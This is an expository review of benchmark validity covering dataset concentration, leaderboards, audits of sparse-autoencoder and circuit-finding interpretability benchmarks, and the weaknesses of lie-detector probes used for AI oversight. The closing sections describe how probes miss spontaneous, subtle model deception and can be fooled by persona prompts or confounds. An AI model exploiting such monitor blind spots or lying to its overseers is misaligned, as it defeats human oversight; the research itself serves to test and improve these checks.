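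*Strategic Evaluation* analyzes mathematically what happens when a developer sees the scoring rule and then picks the model with the highest expected score. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best model for society. This is a worst-case result, meaning that every such selection fails for some set of tasks and priorities. It doesn't show how often real developers narrow their training to the published tasks, and the paper's experiment is a simulation based on MMLU-Pro scores. Narrowing also does less harm if skills are closely linked, because training for the listed tasks would then improve many of the others.

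### Research concentrated on a few datasets

Competition for rank also affects which problems a whole field works on. Koch and colleagues studied this with records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition or machine translation. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes:

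G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use per dataset. Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Five datasets with 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 uses would have a corrected coefficient of 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020.

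Dataset use had become more concentrated since 2015. The team used a statistical model that allowed for the size and age of each task, and estimated that concentration rose by 0.113. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on how the team set up the model. Across all fields, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare results if everyone uses a different dataset. Few institutions can afford to make large datasets, too. The study measures how concentrated research was, not how much of that concentration came from competition for rank. But it does show how much research can depend on a few datasets. Face recognition papers mostly used eight, and the creators of two later withdrew them, in one case over serious ethical violations.

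### What agreement on a benchmark shows

Researchers might settle on a dataset because they have compared the alternatives and agree that it captures the problem best, or because reviewers will recognise it and earlier results are easy to find. Usage figures look the same in both cases, so finding out why researchers chose a dataset requires other evidence.

In half of the computer vision fields that Koch and colleagues studied, at least 71.9% of dataset uses were of datasets made for a different task. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset made for image generation. Most fields had created more datasets of their own than they had borrowed, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the borrowing. Habit and convenience are a likely explanation, though researchers sometimes relabel a borrowed dataset to suit the new task. Borrowing was less common in language research, where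 borrowed datasets made up less than 27.4% of uses in half of the fields.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, a 2023 study of language research, draws on interviews with senior researchers, who recalled a community so small that everybody knew each other and judged systems by watching demonstrations. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew too large for that. Some interviewees saw benchmarks as a way to organise progress once personal networks no longer could.

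Researchers can use a benchmark to compare results even if they disagree about what it measures. This is a large part of why benchmarks are useful, but it also makes wide adoption poor evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. Dehghani and colleagues compare a benchmark's early growth to a post going viral, since early citations attract more users. Agreement on which results should make researchers abandon the benchmark would be better evidence that they share an understanding of what it measures.

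### The case for leaderboards

The strongest defenders of leaderboards credit them with much of the recent progress in AI. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues that a field progresses faster when it combines three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on a common task with a public leaderboard. A researcher can then reproduce a rival's result within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Koch and colleagues, despite their worries, agree that benchmarks let researchers quickly decide which contributions are worth building on.

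ImageNet's record supports part of this case. Models that ranked higher on the old images mostly ranked higher on newly collected ones too, so the competition was selecting for real improvement. Donoho also points to CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that has run since 1994 and recorded gradual improvement long before DeepMind's well-known win. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise describes benchmarks as having driven progress, though it says they are now in crisis.

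It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from leaderboards, because Donoho's three practices spread while computing power and investment increased enormously. Donoho argues that competitions had already produced large improvements in areas such as fingerprint and speech recognition using older methods. That makes it less likely that deep learning explains all of the progress, but it doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of funding.

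Donoho also accepts that a leaderboard can steer a field towards one winner's method. After AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, money and attention went to the technology behind it. Donoho cites later work showing that a different design, which is easier to explain and needs much less computing power to run, could have produced the same jump in accuracy. If somebody had entered that design in 2012, researchers might have spent the next decade improving it.

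The defence applies best to open competitions. Donoho criticises some of DARPA's older challenges for letting contestants keep their methods secret, because the other teams learned who had won but not necessarily how. Much of today's competition between commercial models has the same weakness. When a closed model reaches the top of Chatbot Arena, other researchers can see its rank but can't inspect its training or count the variants its developer discarded.

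## Interpretability benchmarks tested for the same faults

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so interpretability benchmarks rely on proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for something researchers can't observe directly. A proxy metric can saturate or reward shortcuts like any other score, and it can also fail to track what it stands for.

The case for building benchmarks anyway starts with interpretability's record of findings that did not hold up. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's answer, caused great excitement, as did descriptions of single neurons and, later, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Each time, follow-up work showed that some of the most attractive findings were noise or held only for hand-picked examples. In one experiment, researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, a simple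 microprocessor that engineers understand completely, and got plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. In most of machine learning, a low benchmark score soon exposes a bad idea even if the researchers' own statistics are weak, but interpretability researchers have had no such check.

But a benchmark filters out bad ideas only if better methods score higher on it. Researchers have now tested whether better SAE methods do.

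### What SAEBench measures

A language model's activations at one point in the network form a list of a few thousand numbers, x. Many researchers suspect that the model represents far more concepts than that, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions by approximating the activations as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

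The d's are directions that the SAE learns, and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any input. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce x accurately with few active features. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the learned directions are the ones the model uses, because many different sets of directions can reproduce the same activations about equally well.

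SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It has six metrics of general quality in addition to measures of reconstruction.

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Picks the few SAE features most informative about a concept, such as a text's language, and trains a classifier on those alone (5 datasets) |
| sae-probes | Does the same with 113 datasets and more careful training of the classifier |
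| Autointerp | One language model describes an SAE feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it |
| RAVEL | Edits SAE features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, and checks that other facts stay the same |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Trains a classifier on biased data, such as texts in which all doctors are men, then removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much bias disappears |
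| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Removes the N features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that other professions are still easy to recognise |

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited these six metrics in three ways. Chanin co-wrote SAEBench, so the audit does not come from a rival. But Chanin also co-wrote the synthetic data for one of the tests, so the audit relies partly on Chanin's own assumptions about what true features look like.

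### Scoring the same SAE five times

If a metric gives the same SAE a different score on each run, small score differences between SAEs mean little. Chanin ran every metric five times on one widely used SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, changing only the random seed, which affects choices such as which SAE features a metric samples.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Smallest reliable difference |
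|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher has scored each of two SAEs once. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the 95% threshold is 2.78 × s√2, or about 3.93s, instead of the usual 2.77s.

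Most of the metrics are quite repeatable, but TPP is the main exception. At the usual setting of 10 removed features, this SAE's average TPP score was 0.025, and another SAE's score would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be meaningful.

### Synthetic data with known features

Even a perfectly repeatable metric can measure the wrong thing. To test for that, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can calculate, which requires artificial data.

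*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates such data from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most features also belong to a hierarchy, in which a specific feature (such as "golden retriever") can be active only when a more general one ("dog") is.

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these data. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality by pairing each of its directions with a known direction and averaging the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs agrees with their ranking by true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

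| Metric | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features used) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 features removed) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 features removed) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well. TPP was useless at its usual setting of 10 features removed. SCR looked acceptable at that setting, but with 500 features removed, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

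Chanin also built an oracle, an artificial SAE containing exact copies of the 4,096 most common true features. Even at SCR's usual setting, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it holds each concept in a single feature, so removing ten features also destroys nine that have other uses. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

SCR's agreement with true quality also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the synthetic data with different feature statistics. But the altered versions had only five trained SAEs each, and a ranking of five items can change a lot by chance, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

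Sparse probing also saturated in this test when it used 16 features to detect a single true feature. Almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A saturation index would detect that the scores were tightly bunched, but not that the SAEs differed.

Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL this way because autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. The synthetic data also represent every feature as a linear direction, which may not be true of real models. A metric that fails under these simple conditions is hard to trust, but one that passes may still fail on a real model.

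### Whether scores improve during training

For the third test, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 and scored them at 28 points during training. A quality metric should generally rise as an SAE trains. Most of the metrics did, but TPP fell for all four SAEs at settings that remove 50 or more features, and SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting. The steeper SCR decline was 0.065 per billion training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 0.09 over most of the run. That total is three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR in the earlier table.

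With 500 features removed, TPP tracked true quality on synthetic data (+0.60), but its score fell as SAEs were trained on a real model. Longer training may have made these SAEs worse in some way that doesn't show up in reconstruction, or TPP may behave differently on synthetic data. Either way, a researcher can't take a higher TPP score as a sign of a better SAE.

Researchers usually compare much more similar SAEs, such as two versions with one setting changed. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a single design, three times each, and split the variation in every score into differences between variants, between training runs and between checkpoints. If a score were pure noise, differences between variants would make up more than 20% of its variation less than once in 1,000 trials. Only 7 of 34 scores exceeded 20%, counting each setting of a metric separately. Four of the seven were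 basic measures, such as reconstruction error. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two settings of sae-probes.

The four variants may be about equally good, in which case a metric that can't separate them isn't at fault. But with most of these metrics, a researcher who compares similar SAEs in a single run will get a winner that depends largely on luck. Different metrics also produced different rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

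Of the six metrics, sae-probes did best overall. The spread in its scores across the four different SAEs was 5 to 7 times the jitter between checkpoints, compared with about 2 times for autointerp. Chanin credits sae-probes' 113 datasets and more careful classifier training, and recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more clearly than any of the six quality metrics did, with a spread 14 times its jitter. It is still a poor target because it gives better scores to the wrong SAEs.

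Most SAEs choose all their active features at once. A design called Matching Pursuit picks them one at a time, choosing the feature that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit reconstructed their synthetic data better than any other design but matched the true features poorly. The design that matched them best, called Matryoshka, was poor at reconstruction.

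They then squeezed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, so that unrelated directions overlapped more. Reconstruction got worse for ordinary SAEs, as expected. It improved for Matching Pursuit, but the features it learned matched the true ones less closely. Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error, much as models exploit annotation artifacts. In SAE evaluation, this kind of shortcut has so far been observed only on synthetic data.

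Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even larger mismatch. They generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs the right number of features. When all features were equally common, three of four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the true features (3 of 3,200 in one case). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

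The features in these data are unusually close together. By a rough calculation, each feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.4, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, so the recovery rates may be too pessimistic for real models. The results still show that a method can get a respectable reconstruction score while finding almost none of the true features.

Some of the more reliable SAEBench metrics also don't test the SAE's decoder, because they depend only on when features activate. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE so that every feature pointed in the wrong direction. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and autointerp scores didn't change. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the SCR and TPP scores fell to roughly zero. SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against, can therefore detect a fault that the best metric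 can't.

### SAEs that are partly random

Another way to test a metric is to apply it to something that shouldn't score well. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 with one part fixed at random values. The table gives results for SAEs with about 160 active features. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The causal editing score comes from RAVEL.

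| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction stays near its random starting point | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | All directions | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Frozen encoder | The inputs that each feature responds to, apart from a threshold | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The baselines scored 0.87 on autointerp, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

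The most striking matches come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise its similarity to that feature from about 0 to about 0.6. The encoder is also trained without this constraint, so a soft-frozen SAE may have found a good deal of real structure.

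The fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing. A frozen decoder matches a trained one on sparse probing because sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, as the shuffled-decoder test shows.

Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and the usual number of active features. It scored 0.744 on sparse probing, against 0.858 for the trained SAE. If guessing gets 0.5, the random SAE had about two thirds of the trained one's advantage over guessing. Trained SAEs therefore do better than random ones on these metrics, but an SAE that has learned nothing can still score 0.74, which looks like moderate success.

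### Simple alternatives to SAEs

SAEs have also done worse than simpler methods, and Chanin cites three such results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression on the model's activations beat classifiers built on SAE features, including when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's behaviour, Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than both prompting the model and adding the average difference between activations with and without a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems on a safety-related classification task and made SAE research a lower priority.

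The synthetic data reproduce part of this pattern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score to measure how well each SAE feature detects its true feature. The score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, and logistic regression averaged 0.974.

However, logistic regression has a great advantage in these comparisons because it is trained on labeled examples of a concept that someone has already named. An SAE learns its features without labels and might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The comparisons are therefore good evidence against using an SAE to detect something that researchers can already label, but weak evidence about discovery, which SAEBench hardly measures. Autointerp comes closest to measuring it because it starts from the SAE's own features. On that test, the entirely random SAE scored 0.694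 and the trained one scored 0.790.

Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how SAEs are evaluated, not SAEs themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think SAE designs can be improved, since current ones fall short even on data that perfectly fit the assumptions SAEs make.

### MIB and the search for circuits

SAEBench can only compare SAEs with one another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare different kinds of methods on the same tasks. The first of its two tracks is about circuits, small sets of components and connections that are enough for a model to do a task.

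One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "Nick and John visited a shop, and Nick offered a nail to", where the answer is "John". To test a proposed circuit, the benchmark runs the model on an altered sentence, for example with "Bob" in place of the second "Nick", and saves its internal values. It then runs the original sentence but replaces everything outside the circuit with the saved values. If the circuit contains what matters, the model should still prefer "John". The score for one circuit is its faithfulness:

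f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with every component replaced, f is 0.75.

The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, because larger circuits usually do better. It combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

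A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, but the best method on Gemma 2 scored 3.20 on the sentence task. Models contain components that make the right answer less likely, so a circuit without them can favor "John" more strongly than the whole model does. CPR is useful for finding components that help with a task, as Mueller and colleagues intended, but a very high CPR suggests that the circuit behaves differently from the model. The same method also had an almost perfect CMD of 0.04, because Mueller and colleagues built a different circuit for each score. For CPR they kept the connections that helped most, and for CMD those with the largest effect in either direction.

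Neither score measures whether a circuit is the right one. To check that, Mueller and colleagues included a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. The method they found best overall scored 0.71. A cruder related method scored 0.78, although its CMD on the sentence task with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was about ten times worse (0.29 compared with 0.03). The method that measures each connection's effect exactly had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2 but an AUROC of only 0.28, worse than guessing.

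One small model isn't enough to show that CMD is a bad proxy. Researchers also can't be sure that a model trained in the normal way has learned the algorithm they expect, and a model forced to use a particular algorithm may no longer resemble a normal one.

### MIB and the search for variables

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's activations. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The benchmark runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and takes the part of the activations that supposedly stores whether there is one. It then inserts that part while the model works on 17 + 25, which does have a carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should leave out the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

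Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the best directions from examples of the variable, performed best. SAE features generally did no better than the model's own neurons. On one multiple-choice task with Gemma 2, swaps worked 95% of the time with DAS, 84% with selected neurons and 73% with selected SAE features, on average across the model's layers. DAS's lead is unsurprising because it trains on the same measure that the benchmark scores. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative because the same procedure selected both.

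Some of the track is already saturated. If a method can use its best layer, swapping the entire list of activations scores 100% for the answer variable in that task, even without any search for features. Averages across layers still separate the methods, because swapping the entire list works badly in most layers.

### The 2025 shared task

MIB has public test sets and private ones that only its organisers can see. In the sentence task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Researchers can test ideas on the public set but have to upload their circuits or variables for an official score.

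BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four teams took part. Three submitted a total of eight methods for finding circuits, and one submitted two methods for finding variables. Many entries covered only a few of the tasks and models.

Arad and colleagues report notable gains, but the gains depend on the metric. One team combined several existing methods and raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on the sentence task from 2.30 to 2.43. Both numbers are far above 1, so the increase doesn't show that the new circuit explains the model better. On CMD, the best entries for GPT-2 matched the best earlier method at 0.02, which is also close to saturation.

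Arad and colleagues also describe all the entries as comparable to or better than the strongest baselines, which isn't true of every result in their tables. One method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba. On Qwen 2.5, the best baseline had a CMD of 0.01 and a random circuit had 0.72.

The private test set for the simplest multiple-choice task has 50 items, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. A new method for finding variables beat DAS there by 95% to 94% for one variable and by 81% to 77% for another. Averaging over layers and comparing methods on the same items make these figures somewhat more precise than a single accuracy, but the one-point difference is still far too small to matter.

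### When the map does the model's work

The same team's gains were larger on questions about cities. With Meta's Llama 3.1, DAS scored 58% at finding the variable for a city's country, and both of the team's new methods scored 70%. DAS can only rotate the space of activations, while the new methods add non-linear functions that can also bend it.

That flexibility can lead this kind of test to support a false hypothesis. A model that has memorised the answer to every sum must still encode in its activations which sum it was given. A flexible enough map can read the two numbers from those activations, compute whether adding them requires a carry and store the result in a separate coordinate. When the benchmark switches that coordinate to "no carry" during 17 + 25, the reverse map can return the activations for another sum whose answer is 32, such as 11 + 21. The model then answers 32, as the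 carrying hypothesis predicts, and the benchmark counts a success, even though the map computed the carry and the model only recalled a memorised answer.

Arad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues as showing that non-linear maps can find potentially any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Researchers had already seen a simpler form of this problem with probes, which oversight researchers also use as lie detectors. A powerful enough probe can learn to do a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model.

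This may have inflated the shared-task scores, but the evidence is mixed. The more flexible of the two new methods did no better on the city questions than the simpler one, and it used its extra network only during training. If flexibility alone had produced the gains, the more flexible method should have gained more. Arad and colleagues call for further controls to show that the variables are really in the model.

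### Test-set reuse and competition

These benchmarks have not been tested for adaptive overfitting. SAEBench's datasets are public, so anyone developing an SAE can run it repeatedly and keep whatever scores best, as researchers did with ImageNet's validation images. Neither the audit nor the baseline studies check whether SAEs that lead on SAEBench also lead on fresh data from the same sources. MIB's organisers could compare public and private scores, as the Kaggle study did, but Arad and colleagues report only private ones. MIB also had only ten methods from four teams, which left far less opportunity for overfitting than in Kaggle competitions with thousands of submissions.

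Researchers may still have overfitted to particular tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that interpretability researchers had studied heavily, the sentence task and arithmetic, and two they had hardly studied, a simple multiple-choice task and a set of school science questions. With Llama 3.1, the best overall method had a CMD of 0.01 and 0.00 on the heavily studied tasks, compared with 0.14 on the simple multiple-choice task and 0.11 and 0.22 on the easier and harder science questions. Years of developing methods on the familiar tasks would produce this pattern, but so would the other tasks being harder, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

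Competition for rank is a plausible problem, but the small number of entries suggests that it is still weak. The main risk for now is that the winning score reflects noise. If a researcher scores ten equally good SAEs once each and reports the best, luck raises an SCR score of 0.35 (with 500 features removed) by about 0.034 on average, or 10%. It raises a sae-probes score of 0.80 by only 0.003.

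## Oversight benchmarks tested for the same faults

Benchmarks for lie detection have a problem with ground truth, because whether a model has lied depends on what it believes, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore usually produce lies on purpose and test detectors on those, but their methods leave clues in the data, much as crowd workers did when they wrote contradictions. Benchmarks for debate and reward models have a different weakness, which is that their usual scores poorly predict what happens when a developer uses these methods to train a model.

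### How a probe learns to detect lies

Many lie detectors are linear probes. Researchers record a model's activations, x, during honest and dishonest answers, then fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, in this formula:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until P(lie) is high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. The probe can use anything in the activations that differs between the two groups.

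*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for training a probe. Researchers write two system prompts, which are instructions given to the model before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. After each prompt, they insert the same statement as the model's answer, but cut it off early, as in "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.

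The two groups of answers now have identical text and differ only in the system prompt. Researchers hope the probe will detect an intention to deceive, but it can do equally well in training by detecting any other trace of the prompt, such as the earlier use of the word "deceptive".

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of token. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. The researchers conclude that the probes capture intent rather than content. The result would look much the same if the probes had learned the wording of the prompts.

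The probe with the standard prompts did badly on some other datasets. On one part of MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, its AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. But probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20% reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Again, probes scored far better on test data made in the same way as their training data than on other datasets.

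Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. They used the test scores to choose, so part of this gain is luck, and they present it as an upper limit. When they used separate validation examples to pick a single probe, it averaged 0.721.

### Two answers under the same prompt

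*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. For example, the assistant confirmed that the 1969 Moon landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist said it was staged on a film set.

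The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the one the model gives as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user receives the same false information regardless of why the model gives it.

In the basic version of the test, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score from the prompt alone, just as a hypothesis-only classifier can predict a label without the premise. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the persona prompt. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3, where 1 means the probe rates every true answer as more honest than every false one.

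| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, older version | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
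| DolusChat (truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt) | 0.906 | 0.901 |

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instruct a model to be honest or to lie, ask it afterwards whether it lied, and train a probe on its activations as it answers yes or no. When the true and false answers were both under the persona prompt, this "Did you lie?" probe rated the false one as more honest about two thirds of the time.

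The two probes in the table that barely changed are also the two whose training prompts didn't differ between true and false answers. That is probably part of the reason, but not all of it. On Gemma 4, a newer model from Google, the probe trained on true and false statements fell from 0.672 to 0.215, while the DolusChat probe rose from 0.905 to 0.955.

Another possible explanation is that the probes fail whenever the model wouldn't have given the answer under that prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by putting both answers under the assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, so an out-of-place answer alone is not enough to make it fail.

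The swapped test is artificial in one respect, because a model playing a flat-earther rarely says that the Earth is round. A developer who only wants to know when a model has slipped into a strange persona might still find the 0.901 encouraging, but the 0.328 is the relevant figure for identifying which of the model's statements are false.

### Three tests for other clues

True answers usually have other things in common besides being true. Von Klinski and colleagues built three small datasets in which one of these regularities points the wrong way:

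- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. Here the model first sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer to the next question more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree. The true answer contradicts Nora.
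- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the false one as [11], so only the false answer follows the instruction.

On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956 on that test but 0 on persona belief, so it was hardly reliable either.

The team's new probe got a perfect score on all three tests, which they say is not very surprising. Its training data already separate truth from compliance and likelihood. For example, the data include questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, asked after an instruction always to answer "No". The probe trains on both possible answers and learns to classify the true one, "Yes", as honest, even though that answer breaks the instruction and the model gives it a very low probability.

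The new probe's result on the personas is better evidence, since its training data contained no personas. With both answers under the persona prompt, it scored 0.976 on Llama, compared with 0.885 for a version trained without the forced answers. But the team designed it after seeing where earlier probes failed, so the personas weren't an entirely independent test. On Gemma 3 it scored 0.900, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934.

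The next table compares the three tests with the persona result.

| Probe | Model | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Both answers under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | Llama 3.3 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| "Did you lie?" | Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.171 |
| DolusChat | Llama 3.3 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| DolusChat | Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 0.955 |
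| New probe | Llama 3.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| New probe | Gemma 4 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but did even worse on the personas than it had on Llama. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't found. The DolusChat probe, by contrast, failed the compliance test on Llama but handled the personas well. Following a rule about brackets may be a poor stand-in for staying in character. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies, nor does failing one show that it will fail elsewhere.

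### How a pooled score hides a failure

A detector can also get a high score because the benchmark contains few of the lies it misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.94 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. In most of the test cases, they had instructed the model to deceive. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 came without such an instruction.

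They measured, separately for each group, how often the deceptive answer got a higher lie score than the truthful answer in the same scenario. Guessing would give 50%. For instructed lies, the rate was 90% to 100%. For spontaneous lies, it was 53% to 72%, depending on the model and the probe's training data. At the threshold they used, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

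A pooled AUROC can't reveal this, because it is an average over all the lies in the test. Suppose 96% of the lies are instructed, with an AUROC of 1.00, and 4% are spontaneous, with an AUROC of 0.53. The pooled score is 0.96 × 1.00 + 0.04 × 0.53 = 0.98. If half of the lies were spontaneous, the same detector would score 0.77.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle, and many mislead by omission or euphemism. In one, a logistics system tells a religious leader about undetected explosives in nearly the same words as the truthful answer. It is hard to see why a detector should separate the two answers, and some of the labels may be wrong.

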